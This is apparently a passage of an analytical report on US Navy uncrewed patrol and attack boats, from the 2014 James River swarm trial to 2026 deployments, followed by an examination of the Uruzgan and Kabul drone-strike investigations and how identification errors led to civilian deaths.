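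Staffing records would be better evidence that one crew is doing the work of several than an announcement that the system is operational. Multi-aircraft control had that status in 2006 and had flown over Iraq, yet three years later the Air Force chief of staff described one crew per Predator as normal practice. If squadrons kept their combat lines going for a year with clearly fewer than ten crews each, counting everyone on call, then one crew would be doing the work of several. An outside auditor such as GAO could check those numbers against the flying hours and how often a second crew had to step in.

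## Trials and naval service of boats that steer themselves

The patrol boats that press accounts compared with the Predator took part in a two-week trial on the James River in Virginia in August 2014. The Office of Naval Research (ONR), the US Navy's research arm, wanted to show that a group of small boats with nobody aboard could protect a ship. Such boats are called uncrewed surface vessels, whether a person steers them remotely or their own software does.

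### The James River trial

The trial imitated a warship's passage through a narrow strait such as Hormuz. The researchers' ship, the *Relentless*, stood in for the warship, escorted by up to 13 small boats. According to Tucker's *Inside the Navy's Secret Swarm Robot Experiment*, when an "enemy" boat came too close, a helicopter crew spotted it and relayed messages. The escorts turned towards the boat, tracked it with radar and infrared sensors, and surrounded it, close enough together to block its way to the ship. They warned it off with loudspeakers and flashing lights while the ship moved away. As many as eight boats left the escort to do this, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US Navy unveils fleet of unmanned patrol boats*.

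The boats ran on a kit of sensors and software called Control Architecture for Robotic Agent Command and Sensing (CARACaS). Its parts cost about $2,000, and it fits patrol boats the Navy already owns. Once someone alerted the boats to a threat, they planned their own movements and chose whether to encircle the intruder or block its path, based on how it and nearby vessels moved.

One sailor on a command ship supervised the boats and could take over any of them at any moment. A human had to tell the boats which vessel to swarm, according to Defense One's *The US Navy's Autonomous Swarm Boats Can Now Decide What to Attack* (2016). If a boat lost contact with the sailor, it stopped. Two backup systems, each with its own kill switch, could also shut a boat down, according to Defense One's *Navy puts autonomous 'swarmboats' into action* (2014).

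The boats carried a .50-calibre machine gun and a microwave weapon between them, but the trial tested swarming rather than shooting. According to the Office of Naval Research's *The Future Is Now* (2014), a sailor supervising the mission would have to start any firing. Rear Admiral Matthew Klunder, then the chief of naval research, said this sailor would operate the boat remotely. An attack would therefore again require one operator for each boat that fired, just as a Reaper strike reduces fan-out (the number of vehicles one person can supervise) to one at most.

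Software took over the equivalent of flying, one of the five functions of a Reaper crew, and most of the work of pointing sensors, which is easier on a boat because the radar covers all directions at once. People still handled identification, authorisation and weapons release. Tucker contrasted the boats with the two-person Predator and Reaper. The contrast is fair for steering, but the supervisor on the James River did not have to study video of strangers for hours and decide who they were.

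### Whether one sailor replaced 40

Klunder told reporters that a manoeuvre which had required 40 people now took one. The figure depends on how many boats steered themselves and how many sailors each would normally carry. Klunder put the usual crew at three or four, according to the technology magazine CIO, while Popular Science's *Navy Demonstrates Swarm Of Armed Robot Boats* gave it as four to five.

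| Usual crew per boat | Sailors on 13 boats | Sailors on five boats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 39 | 15 |
| 4 | 52 | 20 |
| 5 | 65 | 25 |

Klunder's figure of 40 roughly matches 13 boats with crews of three. But the Office of Naval Research said in its announcement that the boats used "either autonomous or remote control". *U.S. Navy Tests Robot Boat Swarm to Overwhelm Enemies* (Hsu, 2014) reported that, according to programme manager Robert Brizzolara, the advance was having five boats operate together with nobody aboard. Baker, writing for the trade site Naval Technology, also counted five, which worked alongside crewed and remotely controlled boats in a fleet of up to 13.

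The other eight were probably high-speed target boats, which the Navy uses in tests. A photograph in Defense One's 2014 article shows eight of them in front while five other uncrewed boats escort the *Relentless*. The Navy's caption to a picture in Popular Science describes four of the target boats as "remotely operated". NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which helped to develop CARACaS, says on its project page *Fast Formation Control for Multiple Autonomous Seaborne Test Vehicles* that boats on the Navy's test ranges mostly needed one remote operator each.

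Some evidence suggests that the target boats also steered themselves. The Christian Science Monitor described the eight boats that swarmed as self-guided, and a Navy caption published by Federal News Network describes eight target boats moving into blocking positions. The target boats may have run the software for part of the trial.

If only five of the 13 boats steered themselves, one supervisor replaced 15 to 25 sailors. If each of the other eight had a remote operator, nine people ran 13 boats that would ordinarily have carried 39 to 65 sailors. That would still be a large saving, though much less than 40 to one. These figures leave out the engineers, the mechanics and the helicopter crew who found the intruder.

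Klunder expected the fleet to have the system within about a year and thought one operator could eventually control 20 or 30 boats. In autumn 2016 ONR was still running demonstrations with four boats.

### How the software steers a group of boats

ONR began work on CARACaS in 2004 to steer a single boat, and moved on to groups of boats in 2007 or 2008. The team started from software that NASA had developed for the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Brizzolara told CIO that the software needed a lot of adaptation because a rover moves slowly, while a patrol boat has to react at high speed.

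The software repeats a cycle in which each boat first uses radar and cameras to detect other vessels, the shoreline and anything else it must avoid. The boat then radios its detections, position and speed to the other boats, and they combine the reports into one shared picture. Combining the reports is difficult because, as Breaking Defense's *Swarm 2* explains, two boats will detect the same intruder from different angles, and the software will show two intruders if it fails to match their reports.

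Planning software then decides which boat does what. As Tech Briefs, a NASA magazine, described it in 2008, the software takes a set of goals and the vehicle's current state, and produces a plan that meets as many of the goals as resources allow. When something changes, it looks for conflicts and repairs them one at a time, which is much quicker than planning everything again. For example, if a plan required one boat to follow two vessels heading in opposite directions, the software could assign one of the vessels to another boat and leave the rest of the plan unchanged.

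Each boat then plans a route using several routines that recommend movements at the same time. One might recommend closing on the intruder and another staying clear of the shallows. The software combines their recommendations and chooses an action that is good enough, because searching for the best one would take too long.

Finally, the boat must avoid collisions. Kuwata, Wolf and colleagues, in *Safe Maritime Navigation with COLREGS Using Velocity Obstacles*, present a method that also follows the international rules for preventing collisions at sea. A velocity obstacle is the set of speeds and directions that would lead to a collision if the other vessel kept its course. Suppose another vessel is 400 metres away and the boat must stay at least 100 metres from it. The boat is on a collision course if its velocity relative to the other vessel points within this angle of the line between them:

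arcsin(100 / 400) ≈ 14.5 degrees

The boat therefore picks a speed and direction outside that cone. The rules narrow the choice further by specifying which vessel gives way and on which side it passes. Kuwata and colleagues built in the rules for the three main cases, which are crossing, overtaking and meeting head-on. For instance, a boat that meets another head-on should turn right, even if turning left would also avoid a collision.

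In 2014 the boats shared a picture of their surroundings, but each chose its own response. Because they all had the same programming, they tended to choose the same one. Breaking Defense compares this to small children playing football, who all run after the ball and leave the goal empty. A second attacker could have slipped past while every boat surrounded the first.

### Dividing the work in a harbour

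The Office of Naval Research (ONR) tested self-steering boats in the lower Chesapeake Bay from 6 September to 3 October 2016. Four boats guarded the approach to a harbour, according to Moore of WorkBoat magazine. They patrolled a large area of open water until an unknown vessel entered it. The group then chose one boat to approach the vessel quickly and classify it as harmless or suspicious, while the others helped track it or kept patrolling, according to ONR's *Autonomous Swarmboats* (2016).

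Some runs had two intruders. One boat shadowed the first intruder, another went after the second when it appeared, and the other two stayed on patrol. The 2014 software might have sent all four boats after the first intruder.

Wolf, Rahmani and colleagues (2017), who developed the new software, name four behaviours: patrol, track, inspect and trail. The software determined which of them the situation called for, carried them out, and reassigned the work when a vessel arrived or left or when one of the boats developed a problem, so nobody had to give a boat a task during the mission. A supervisor received status updates and could step in, for example by overruling the software on whether a vessel was friend or foe.

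The boats sent little data to each other or to the supervisor. ONR designed them that way because an enemy might jam the radio. A Predator pilot, by contrast, needs an uninterrupted stream of video and commands. This difference also affects staffing, because one person can read status updates from four boats much more easily than watch four live videos.

In the 2016 trial, software took over steering and sensing. It also decided where each boat should go, a decision commanders usually make for a Reaper, and made a first attempt at identification. The trial did not involve authorising or releasing weapons. The boats carried no guns, according to Motherboard, and the software had no attack behaviour loaded.

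The identification test was fairly easy because the boats had to sort vessels by type, which is visible from outside. The team had taught them to recognise certain types of watercraft as "enemy" and others as "friendly". The system could also judge vessels by behaviour, such as how close they came to a ship or port, but the trial did not demonstrate this. Brizzolara said the image recognition worked "very well", though the press accounts include no error rate.

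### Why steering is easier than identifying

A boat is easier to steer automatically than an aircraft, partly because it is slow. The small boat that the US Navy now uses most, the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), has a speed of 22 knots, according to Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026). It moves about 6 metres in half a second, the minimum delay on a Reaper's satellite link, while a Reaper cruising at about 200 knots moves about 50 metres in that time. A boat also has no altitude to control and cannot stall the way an aircraft does.

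A boat that loses its link can also stop. The designers in 2014 could tell a boat to shut down in that case because a drifting boat is usually safe for a while. A Reaper has to keep flying, so it needs a preset emergency route. But stopping is a poor choice in a shipping lane, where a drifting boat is an obstacle, and a worse one in battle. Newer vessels are designed to keep operating. The *Seahawk*, a larger uncrewed vessel, can switch to other communication channels if its main link fails, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities*, which relies on information from the vessel's developer.

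Identifying a hostile boat has none of these advantages. Waves shake both the camera and its target, and rain, fog and humid air blur the picture. Even a clear picture may not be enough, because an attacker can use a fishing boat. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst, told CIO that an attacker may differ from a fishing crew in how the boat turns, how it reacts to being surrounded, or what the people on deck are carrying. Radar can measure the position and movement that determine whether a vessel must give way, but it can't measure whether the crew means harm.

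Attacks are also rare, so even a small error rate causes trouble. Suppose 500 harmless boats pass a naval harbour every day and the software wrongly flags one in 100. The supervisor would get five false alarms a day, or about 18,000 in ten years. If one real attack took place in that time and the software caught it, the supervisor might well dismiss the alarm out of habit. If the boats could fire without approval, nearly all the people in danger would be fishermen and sailors with no hostile intent.

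ONR's main example, the attack on the destroyer USS *Cole*, shows the same difficulty. In October 2000, attackers brought a small boat full of explosives alongside the ship while it refuelled in Yemen, and the explosion killed 17 sailors. Klunder said the boats on the James River would have prevented this. They could have if they had been set to keep every small boat away from the ship. If someone had to designate a target first, as in the 2014 trial, the outcome would have depended on somebody recognising the attackers in time.

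In 2025 the US military's Joint Staff tested a more recent kind of recognition software on three boats. The boats detected and classified vessels playing the enemy, alerted each other and swarmed without further instructions, according to AFCEA's *The U.S. Navy Breaks New Ground With Unmanned Autonomy*. George Galdorisi, who wrote the article and is a director at a Navy research centre, calls the demonstration a breakthrough but says one success is not enough to justify putting the technology ahead of other investments. He reports no figures for false alarms.

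### Two accidents in 2025

On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing a GARC during a Navy test in California when someone mistakenly sent a command that started the GARC's engine. The GARC accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025). Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561* places the accident at Channel Islands Harbor.

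The second accident happened in July, also off California. One uncrewed boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix its software, another ran into its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Jeans, who first reported the accident for Reuters, identified the makers as Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. The Maritime Executive judged from the video that the stalled boat was a Saronic Corsair and the boat that hit it was a BlackSea GARC.

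A person with direct knowledge told Jeans that both accidents came from a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software. A boat and the software that directs it may come from different companies, so each can work properly alone but fail to exchange information correctly with the other. After the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought technology for the tests, paused a contract of almost $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied software for some of the boats. The pause does not prove that L3Harris's software was at fault.

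The June accident resembles several Predator losses in which a command or control setting had an effect that the crew did not expect. In July, stopping did not keep the stalled boat safe because the other boat failed to avoid it, and Jeans does not report why. The Navy has not published how many hours the boats ran in these tests, so an accident rate cannot be calculated.

### Small boats in the fleet

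Fletcher reported for Military Times in January 2026 that the Navy had gone from four small uncrewed boats to hundreds during 2025, and that three new divisions were about to form in San Diego to operate uncrewed vessels. By August 2025, BlackSea had delivered more than 100 GARCs, 16-foot boats that can each carry 1,000 pounds. Operators can drive a GARC by hand or give it a target to follow by radar, and can control several boats separately or as a swarm.

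GARCs patrolled in the Middle East during the war with Iran. A US Central Command spokesman said in IBTimes Singapore's *US Learns Iran Way, Deploys Drone Boats* that by 26 March 2026 they had spent more than 450 hours under way and covered over 2,200 nautical miles. They averaged just under 5 knots, so they spent most of their time moving slowly or waiting. The spokesman called the GARC an "emerging capability" for keeping watch on regional waters. He did not say how many people operated the boats or how much of the time the boats steered themselves.

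Galdorisi's article suggests that people may have done a large share of the work. He writes that most of the Navy's uncrewed craft, whether in the air, on the surface or under water, are still remotely controlled, so somebody has to be at the controls the whole time. He says their operators drive the craft, work its sensors and sort the data. The first two are the jobs of a Reaper's pilot and sensor operator, and the third is much like that of its video analysts. Finding room for all these people is especially hard on a warship.

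The Navy has also created new careers for this work, as the Air Force did for drone pilots in 2010. SURFPAC, which commands the Navy's surface ships in the Pacific, has reported that the first two junior officers in an uncrewed-systems programme completed a 12-month tour with a squadron in California. Enlisted sailors can become robotics warfare specialists, and the first of them serve in Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 32, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time*.

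In tests in April 2025, staff of the US 6th Fleet in Naples, Italy, controlled boats off Portugal through software called Vesuvius Spiral 2. *Naval Engineers Control Unmanned Vessels Across Countries from Mission Operation Center* (Holloway, 2025) reports that the tests confirmed that a single operator could manage several uncrewed vehicles. Holloway, who works in the public affairs office of the Navy centre that developed the software, gives neither the number of vehicles nor any measure of the operator's workload. The tests therefore provide less evidence about fan-out than the laboratory experiments do.

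Some small boats can now use software to carry out a whole interception without steering commands. The shipbuilder HII tested two boats for the Marine Corps in December 2025. The Defense Innovation Unit concluded that they could travel hundreds of miles, wait in an assigned area while watching for threats, and then sprint after a fleeing vessel, according to MarineLink's *Romulus USV Passes Critical Military Test*. Stopping a vessel by mistake might also do less lasting harm than shooting at it.

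### Medium vessels and long voyages

Larger vessels have gone furthest in steering themselves. In 2026 the *Seahawk* joined the aircraft carrier *Theodore Roosevelt*'s strike group, the first operational deployment of a medium uncrewed vessel with a carrier group. In October, Seck (2026) reported in *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys* that the Navy's second-ranking officer wanted such vessels to have a more visible role. The *Seahawk* and its sister *Sea Hunter* are each nearly 135 feet long and mainly carry sensors. After an exercise that summer, *Sea Hunter* travelled more than 2,000 nautical miles from Hawaii to San Diego by itself.

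In May, the Navy chose seven companies to test medium vessels at sea in a competition to supply more of them (U.S. Navy, 2026). The trials assessed whether each vessel could perceive its surroundings, follow the international collision rules and complete a long mission, according to ExecutiveGov's *Navy Awards $1.2B in MUSV Production Agreements to 3 Firms*. The mission required a vessel to run for about 26 hours and more than 360 nautical miles on a single input from its control station, according to The Vanguard USA's *Navy to buy 30 medium uncrewed surface vessels for $1.2B*. Six companies met the requirements. In September, the Navy ordered ten vessels from each of three of them. The vessels cost an average of $40 million each, and the first is due before October 2027, according to Military Times' *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M* (2026).

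The trial is strong evidence for automatic steering, because it lasted more than a day and several companies' vessels passed. It also shows that steering now does little to limit how many vessels one person can supervise. If giving that single input took ten minutes, the fan-out formula would give 157 vessels per operator. Nobody could supervise that many if the vessels kept finding suspicious boats, so the practical limit depends on how often a vessel meets something that a person has to judge.

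The Navy also requires these vessels to be able to stop all radio emissions on command and continue by themselves, according to Defense News' *US Navy selects companies for at-sea MUSV prototype testing* (2026). A silent vessel might still receive orders, but it would steer itself and could not send its operator a picture. An officer who wanted it to attack would have to identify the target from some other source or let the vessel transmit again.

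In another test, a smaller boat, the T38 Devil Ray, spent 192 hours off California with nobody aboard and no escort, according to Shephard Media's *SOF Week 2026*. It went about 400 nautical miles into the Pacific, held its position for a long period and returned. The lack of an escort matters because a boat that needs a crewed escort does little to reduce staffing.

On a long voyage, repairs may be harder to automate than steering. The *Defiant*, a 180-foot ship built for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has no space for people, and its designers intend it to spend up to a year at sea. It set out on a long test voyage in September 2025. DARPA's *NOMARS At-sea Demo* (2025) explains that leaving people out allows a simpler and slimmer ship but leaves nobody aboard to make repairs. The programme's manager, Greg Avicola, calls reliability "the new hardest problem".

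The agency has automated part of the refuelling. In a December 2024 test, an uncrewed ship received a fuel probe without help from anyone on its deck, though the method still needs people on the ship supplying the fuel. Maintenance is the largest job behind a Reaper patrol, so the labour saved at sea will depend a good deal on how much maintenance a vessel needs when it returns to port. The Navy has not published a headcount for its uncrewed vessels comparable to those for the Predator.

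### Attack boats

The first American combat attack by sea drones was in July 2026. US Central Command sent three Corsairs to attack a ship and submarine repair site at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base, Military Times reported. The Navy did not control them, according to The Maritime Executive. Neither report covers how much of the steering the software did. The target was a fixed building or dock, so people could identify it and authorise the attack before the boats left. This avoids the difficulty of telling one moving boat from another.

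On 17 July, Division 32 drove a GARC with an explosive warhead into the side of a retired warship, the *Peleliu*, during an exercise off Hawaii. The blast left a large hole at the waterline. A second GARC filmed the explosion and the missile strikes that followed, which gave the Navy a close view of the damage without risking a crew.

Steering an exploding boat to its target also guides the weapon, so the boat combines two functions that are separate on a Reaper. Software that an engineer would call navigation therefore also takes over the last of the five functions, even if nobody has decided to automate the use of force.

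Ukraine has relied more on people. Jeans reported in August 2025 that its attack boats, which often look like speedboats without seats, were "primarily remote-controlled" and cost close to $250,000 each. By then they had effectively neutralised Russia's Black Sea Fleet. On that description, people still held all five functions, including steering, for most of an attack. Jeans does not say how many operators each boat has. The United States was aiming for boats that move in swarms without human command, at up to a few million dollars each.

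Remote control suits Ukraine's attack boats because each makes one trip and needs operators only until it explodes, whereas a patrol needs an operator around the clock. A navy can justify even a full crew for every boat when the mission is short and the target is a warship. The United States developed a similar weapon in 1944 and 1945, a radio-controlled boat carrying 4,000 pounds of explosives. In a test, a decommissioned freighter sank two minutes after the boat exploded.

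The weak point of these boats is the link to their operator. A boat that stops when it loses contact, as the James River boats did, is useless for an attack if the enemy can jam the signal near the target. Software that steers the last stretch would solve this, but then nobody could call the boat off. That would give up one advantage a boat has over a missile, the time available to call off an attack. At 22 knots, a boat takes almost three minutes to cover the last nautical mile, long enough for an operator with a working camera and link to notice that the wrong ship is in the way and turn the boat aside.

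## Investigations of mistaken strikes by drone crews

On 21 February 2010, two US Army helicopters attacked three vehicles in the Afghan province of Uruzgan and killed as many as 23 civilians. A Predator crew in Nevada had followed the vehicles for more than three hours and described them to American troops as a likely threat. The released part of the Army's investigation file, which is more than 2,000 pages long, is probably the fullest public record of how a drone crew influences a decision to attack.

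The military has published much less about the Reaper strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed ten civilians, seven of them children. There too, people watched for hours and were wrong about whom they were watching.

### The convoy in Uruzgan

Most of the passengers were Hazaras, a persecuted minority, travelling together for safety through an area where the Taliban were strong. They included students, shopkeepers and families on their way to medical appointments, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, in which the geographer Derek Gregory begins reconstructing the attack from the Army's file. The vehicles at first headed towards the village of Khod, where US Special Forces and Afghan troops had landed in the night. The troops had intercepted radio messages about Taliban fighters gathering to attack them, so they were suspicious of anyone who approached.

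The pilot and sensor operator sat in their control station at Creech Air Force Base. Their mission intelligence coordinator, in a room nearby, exchanged typed messages with video analysts in Florida. A civilian contractor led the analysts and oversaw six enlisted personnel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011). The analysts could not speak to the troops in Afghanistan. The pilot decided which of the analysts' observations to radio to the ground controller. The controller was with the Army captain in command at Khod, who could not see the vehicles.

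Gregory compares the messages with the crew's conversation in Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*. The main reports about weapons, children and direction changed as follows:

| Local time | Analysts in Florida | Crew's own discussion | Pilot's report to the ground |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5:34 | Possible weapon on a man in the pickup | Pilot and sensor operator thought they saw a rifle | Possible rifle |
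| 5:36–5:38 | One child, then two, near an SUV | Sensor operator doubted that children would be out at that hour; coordinator had seen none | Two possible children |
| 5:40–5:41 | A man helped a child into the SUV | Pilot and sensor operator saw a scuffle in the pickup | Possible use of human shields |
| About 7:10 | Vehicles leaving the area, too far away to be flanking the troops | Coordinator replied that they might still be flanking | Nothing about the analysts' view |
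| After 7:30 | 21 men, no women and two possible children, later one adolescent | Sensor operator guessed an age of about 12 | Early teens, then one adolescent |

The crew accepted the report of a weapon at once but disputed the reports of children. The pilot complained that the analysts were quicker to report children than rifles. When the analysts' messages mentioned a second child, the pilot passed this on but added the word "possible", later explaining that the crew did this when it was unsure. The analysts had called the weapon "possible" but not the children, at least in the messages as an intelligence officer later read them to investigators. The ground commander therefore heard that the rifle and the children were equally uncertain.

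The word "adolescent" caused another misunderstanding. The lead analyst said she had switched to it after judging that the children were between seven and 13. The ground controller told investigators that he took it to mean a young adult of about 15. He had also told the pilot that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. A seven-year-old could therefore be taken for a potential fighter even though no one had reported anything they believed to be false.

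The crew also took ordinary behaviour as a sign of guilt, so the passengers could have done almost nothing to look harmless. When they stopped to pray at dawn, the sensor operator said this was what the Taliban did. When the passengers got out without visible rifles, the crew assumed the rifles were still in the vehicles.

Shortly before seven, two fighter jets flew over and the vehicles turned west. The analysts concluded that the vehicles were leaving and sent two messages saying so. The pilot never passed this assessment to the ground. Asked why, the pilot said that treating the vehicles as a continuing threat was the "most conservative call" because it protected the American troops. The pilot had reason for caution, since troops wrongly told that an enemy had left might relax too soon. But the pilot could have reported both possibilities and let the ground commander weigh them.

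The analysts made mistakes too. They reported no women, although women were travelling in the vehicles and had got out at the prayer stop. Their last full count was 23 people, but the Army later found that there had been more than 30. Adding viewers could not make up for the poor picture, which the lead analyst said was not clear enough to show what the men were carrying.

### Doubts that did not reach the ground commander

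The Special Forces headquarters at Kandahar also received the video. A captain three weeks into the job ran its operations room overnight while the senior officers slept. The more experienced captain who relieved him that morning noticed that the vehicles were moving away from Khod and went to get the unit's lawyer.

The lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan, arrived shortly after eight and asked how far the vehicles were from the troops. A colleague measured the distance as 12.8 kilometres. Cowan advised the headquarters commander that the grounds for an airstrike were insufficient, because he saw no hostile act or intent in the video and was concerned about the children. The officers agreed to send other helicopters to stop and search the vehicles.

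The ground commander did not know about this plan. He had come to believe that Taliban groups were surrounding his troops, and he cleared the two helicopters already supporting him to attack. He told investigators that he had informed headquarters between 8:20 and 8:30. The daytime captain said headquarters would have stopped the attack if it had known. Investigators could not establish who was right because the logs available to them ended at 6:50.

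Several people had also misjudged the distance. The ground commander thought the vehicles could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes, while one of the helicopter pilots estimated three hours. To cover 12.8 kilometres in 20 minutes, they would have had to average about 38 kilometres an hour in a straight line through mountains, but for much of the morning they had rarely exceeded 16. The colonel in charge of the next headquarters up, at Bagram, pressed for a strike because he thought the vehicles were getting closer. He had missed an icon on the video that showed their direction. One of the investigators said the vehicles were about 5.5 kilometres from Khod when the crew first saw them and 15 kilometres away when the helicopters struck.

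The helicopter crews received the simplest description of all. They heard of at least three weapons and 21 "military-age males" but nothing about adolescents or children, according to a passage by the journalist Andrew Cockburn reprinted on the blog Dead Wild Roses (2015). The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) reports that the crews fired missiles and rockets, then stopped when they saw brightly coloured clothing, a sign that women and children were present. The Predator, which had one missile left, did not fire.

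### Findings and punishments after Uruzgan

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the Army's investigation, found that the Predator crew had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was anything other than an attacking force, and called its reporting inaccurate and unprofessional. He also blamed the headquarters for failing to analyse the situation and give the ground commander evidence that the vehicles were not a threat. The two command posts then waited 12 hours to report the likely civilian casualties, which they were supposed to report immediately.

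General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, formally reprimanded four officers, including battalion and brigade leaders, and gave two junior officers milder admonishments, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). These were administrative penalties, though the Los Angeles Times noted that a reprimand usually ends an officer's career. McHale had recommended action against three Army commanders and three staff officers. Families received $5,000 for each relative killed.

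None of the six was on the Predator crew. McHale could criticise the crew but could not recommend punishing it, because his investigation was for the Army and the crew was in the Air Force. McChrystal asked the Air Force to investigate. Brigadier General Robert Otto did, and agreed that the crew's "faulty communications clouded the picture" but found no inappropriate bias towards using force. The Air Force released only five of the 38 pages of Otto's report, so outsiders cannot check how he reached that conclusion.

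As evidence of bias, one of McHale's investigators identified 19 passages in the transcript in which the crew seemed predisposed to confirm a target, and 13 in which it altered the analysts' assessments to fit. The crew's squadron commander replied that these were private remarks, made partly out of frustration with hesitant analysts, and that the pilot never let them affect the radio reports. That defence is hard to accept on the flanking question, because the pilot left the analysts' view out of those reports.

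The evidence better supports the squadron commander's claim that the ground controller was eager for an attack before the drone crew became involved. The crew of an AC-130 gunship that watched the vehicles earlier in the night had also discussed them as a likely target. Gregory concludes that the drone crew adopted and then strengthened an interpretation that others had started.

*The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) explains the same conversation differently. Holder argues that the people involved had decided a strike was desirable and focused on meeting the legal conditions for it. They looked for weapons, men of fighting age and movements they could describe as tactical. In Holder's view, they did not knowingly misdescribe civilians, but they had an incentive to interpret unclear evidence in ways that kept the strike permissible.

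Holder's account fits the exchanges about age particularly well. It also suggests that an extra checklist might not help much, since a crew that wants to satisfy a rule may look for evidence that it has. But Holder studied only this incident and acknowledges having no comparable data from other incidents.

### The Kabul strike

The strike in Kabul came during the American evacuation of Afghanistan. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans outside the airport, and commanders expected another attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine, citing the final investigation, reported that a strike cell (a team that coordinates surveillance and attacks) working from Qatar made a series of mistaken assumptions over eight hours.

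The team was following a white Toyota Corolla that it believed was part of an Islamic State plot and might contain explosives. The driver, Zemerai Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. A Hellfire missile hit the car at his family's home and killed him and nine relatives, the youngest aged two.

General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of US Central Command, admitted on 17 September that the strike had been a mistake. The New York Times later obtained a redacted 66-page investigation by his command. According to Common Dreams, the Times reporter Azmat Khan found from the document that officials had known early on that the strike had probably killed civilians, including children, while saying otherwise in public.

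Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led a second investigation and interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved in the strike. He found that those involved had believed the car was an imminent threat, and he blamed the mistake on confirmation bias, poor communication and the tense situation, according to Stars and Stripes (2021). Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. Once the team suspected Ahmadi, his ordinary stops and errands seemed to fit the plot.

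The video showed a child in the strike zone two minutes before the launch, but the strike cell missed the child. Said told reporters that the evidence was "100% not obvious" unless someone was looking for it, according to TRT World's *Pentagon absolves itself of misconduct after drone strike in Afghanistan*. A viewer who knew what had happened would find the child more easily, but looking for children is part of the job before a strike on a family home. The difficulty of spotting the child therefore explains the failure without showing that two minutes was too short to prevent it.

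Said found no breach of the laws of war, no criminal conduct and no negligence. He recommended no discipline and left any decision on punishment to the commanders. Steven Kwon, who ran Ahmadi's organisation, asked how a fatal mistake could happen without anyone acting wrongly. In December 2021, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted the commanders' advice to punish nobody.

The legal conclusion depends partly on what the people involved could reasonably have believed at the time, so a wrong decision can be lawful. A finding that a strike was lawful therefore doesn't settle whether the procedure was good enough. Said advised against generalising from a "very unique" strike carried out under great pressure. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that the errors raise broader questions about how the United States chooses targets. The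 Uruzgan strike supports that argument to some extent, because it involved similar errors 11 years earlier, in a rural operation with different people.

### Which functions failed

Both strikes failed mainly at identification, and that error then carried over into authorisation.

| Function | Uruzgan | Kabul |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flying | Kept the vehicles in view for hours | No flying error in the published findings |
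| Pointing the sensors | Camera followed the vehicles, but could not show clearly what people carried | Video included a child before launch |
| Identifying | Crew doubted reports of children and omitted the view that the vehicles were leaving | Strike cell mistook an aid worker's car for a bomber's |
| Authorising | Ground commander approved without hearing the lawyer's objection | Strike cell acted on the mistaken identification |
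| Releasing and guiding | Helicopters hit the vehicles, then stopped | Missile hit the intended car |

Software that flew the aircraft and pointed the cameras perfectly would not have removed the main causes of either disaster. But several mistakes in Uruzgan were about distance and direction, which computers handle easily. A display of the vehicles' distance from Khod, with realistic travel times, could have shown the ground commander that he had more than 20 minutes.

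Giving the ground controller direct access to the analysts' messages would also have helped, without any new autonomy. The ground commander would have seen "child" before anyone changed it to "possible child", and learned that the analysts thought the vehicles were leaving. He might still have ordered the attack, but he would have known that people watching the same video disagreed.

### What the second person contributed

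In Uruzgan, the sensor operator could have objected throughout most of the pursuit, but was usually the one who dismissed the reports of children or looked for a road by which the vehicles could return. At 7:22 the pilot admitted not knowing where the vehicles were going. A few minutes later, the sensor operator suggested that they might soon be able to turn east, towards the troops. This suggestion helped to settle a doubt that the pilot should probably have reported.

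The coordinator once suggested that the people in the vehicles had given up and were leaving, but said so only on the intercom, did not mention that the analysts thought this, and dropped the idea as soon as the pilot thought the vehicles were turning south. The analysts, the lawyer, and an officer at Kandahar who wanted to keep watching the vehicles all objected, but they were outside the station and none could speak directly to the ground commander.

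A second opinion is most useful when it is independent. Suppose that each of two people would miss a civilian one time in five. If they judged separately, both would miss the civilian one time in 25, or 4 percent. If the second person simply adopted the first person's view half the time and otherwise judged separately, both would miss the civilian 12 percent of the time:

0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.12

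The pilot and sensor operator sat in the same room, watched the same picture and talked for hours, so their judgements were probably far from independent. The analysts in Florida could not hear the crew's conversation or its radio calls. This may have helped them keep doubting the threat, but it also kept them from knowing that the pilot had withheld their warning.

The military has not published a comparable transcript of what the Reaper's pilot and sensor operator said to each other during the Kabul strike, so the public cannot tell whether either of them had doubts. Said found that better communication between the strike cell and supporting staff might have raised more doubts, though it might not have prevented the strike. He also recommended including someone in the strike cell whose job is to challenge its conclusions. The crew and analysts evidently did not challenge them enough on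 their own.

A drone operator interviewed by Coffee or Die Magazine was astonished by the Kabul deaths because several people had watched every attack he had taken part in. But several people also watched the targets in Kabul and Uruzgan. Adding viewers can take time that troops under attack do not have, as the Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* pointed out in its account of a 2011 Predator strike. In Uruzgan, however, nobody in the convoy was firing, and the officers at Kandahar believed they had time to stop and search it.

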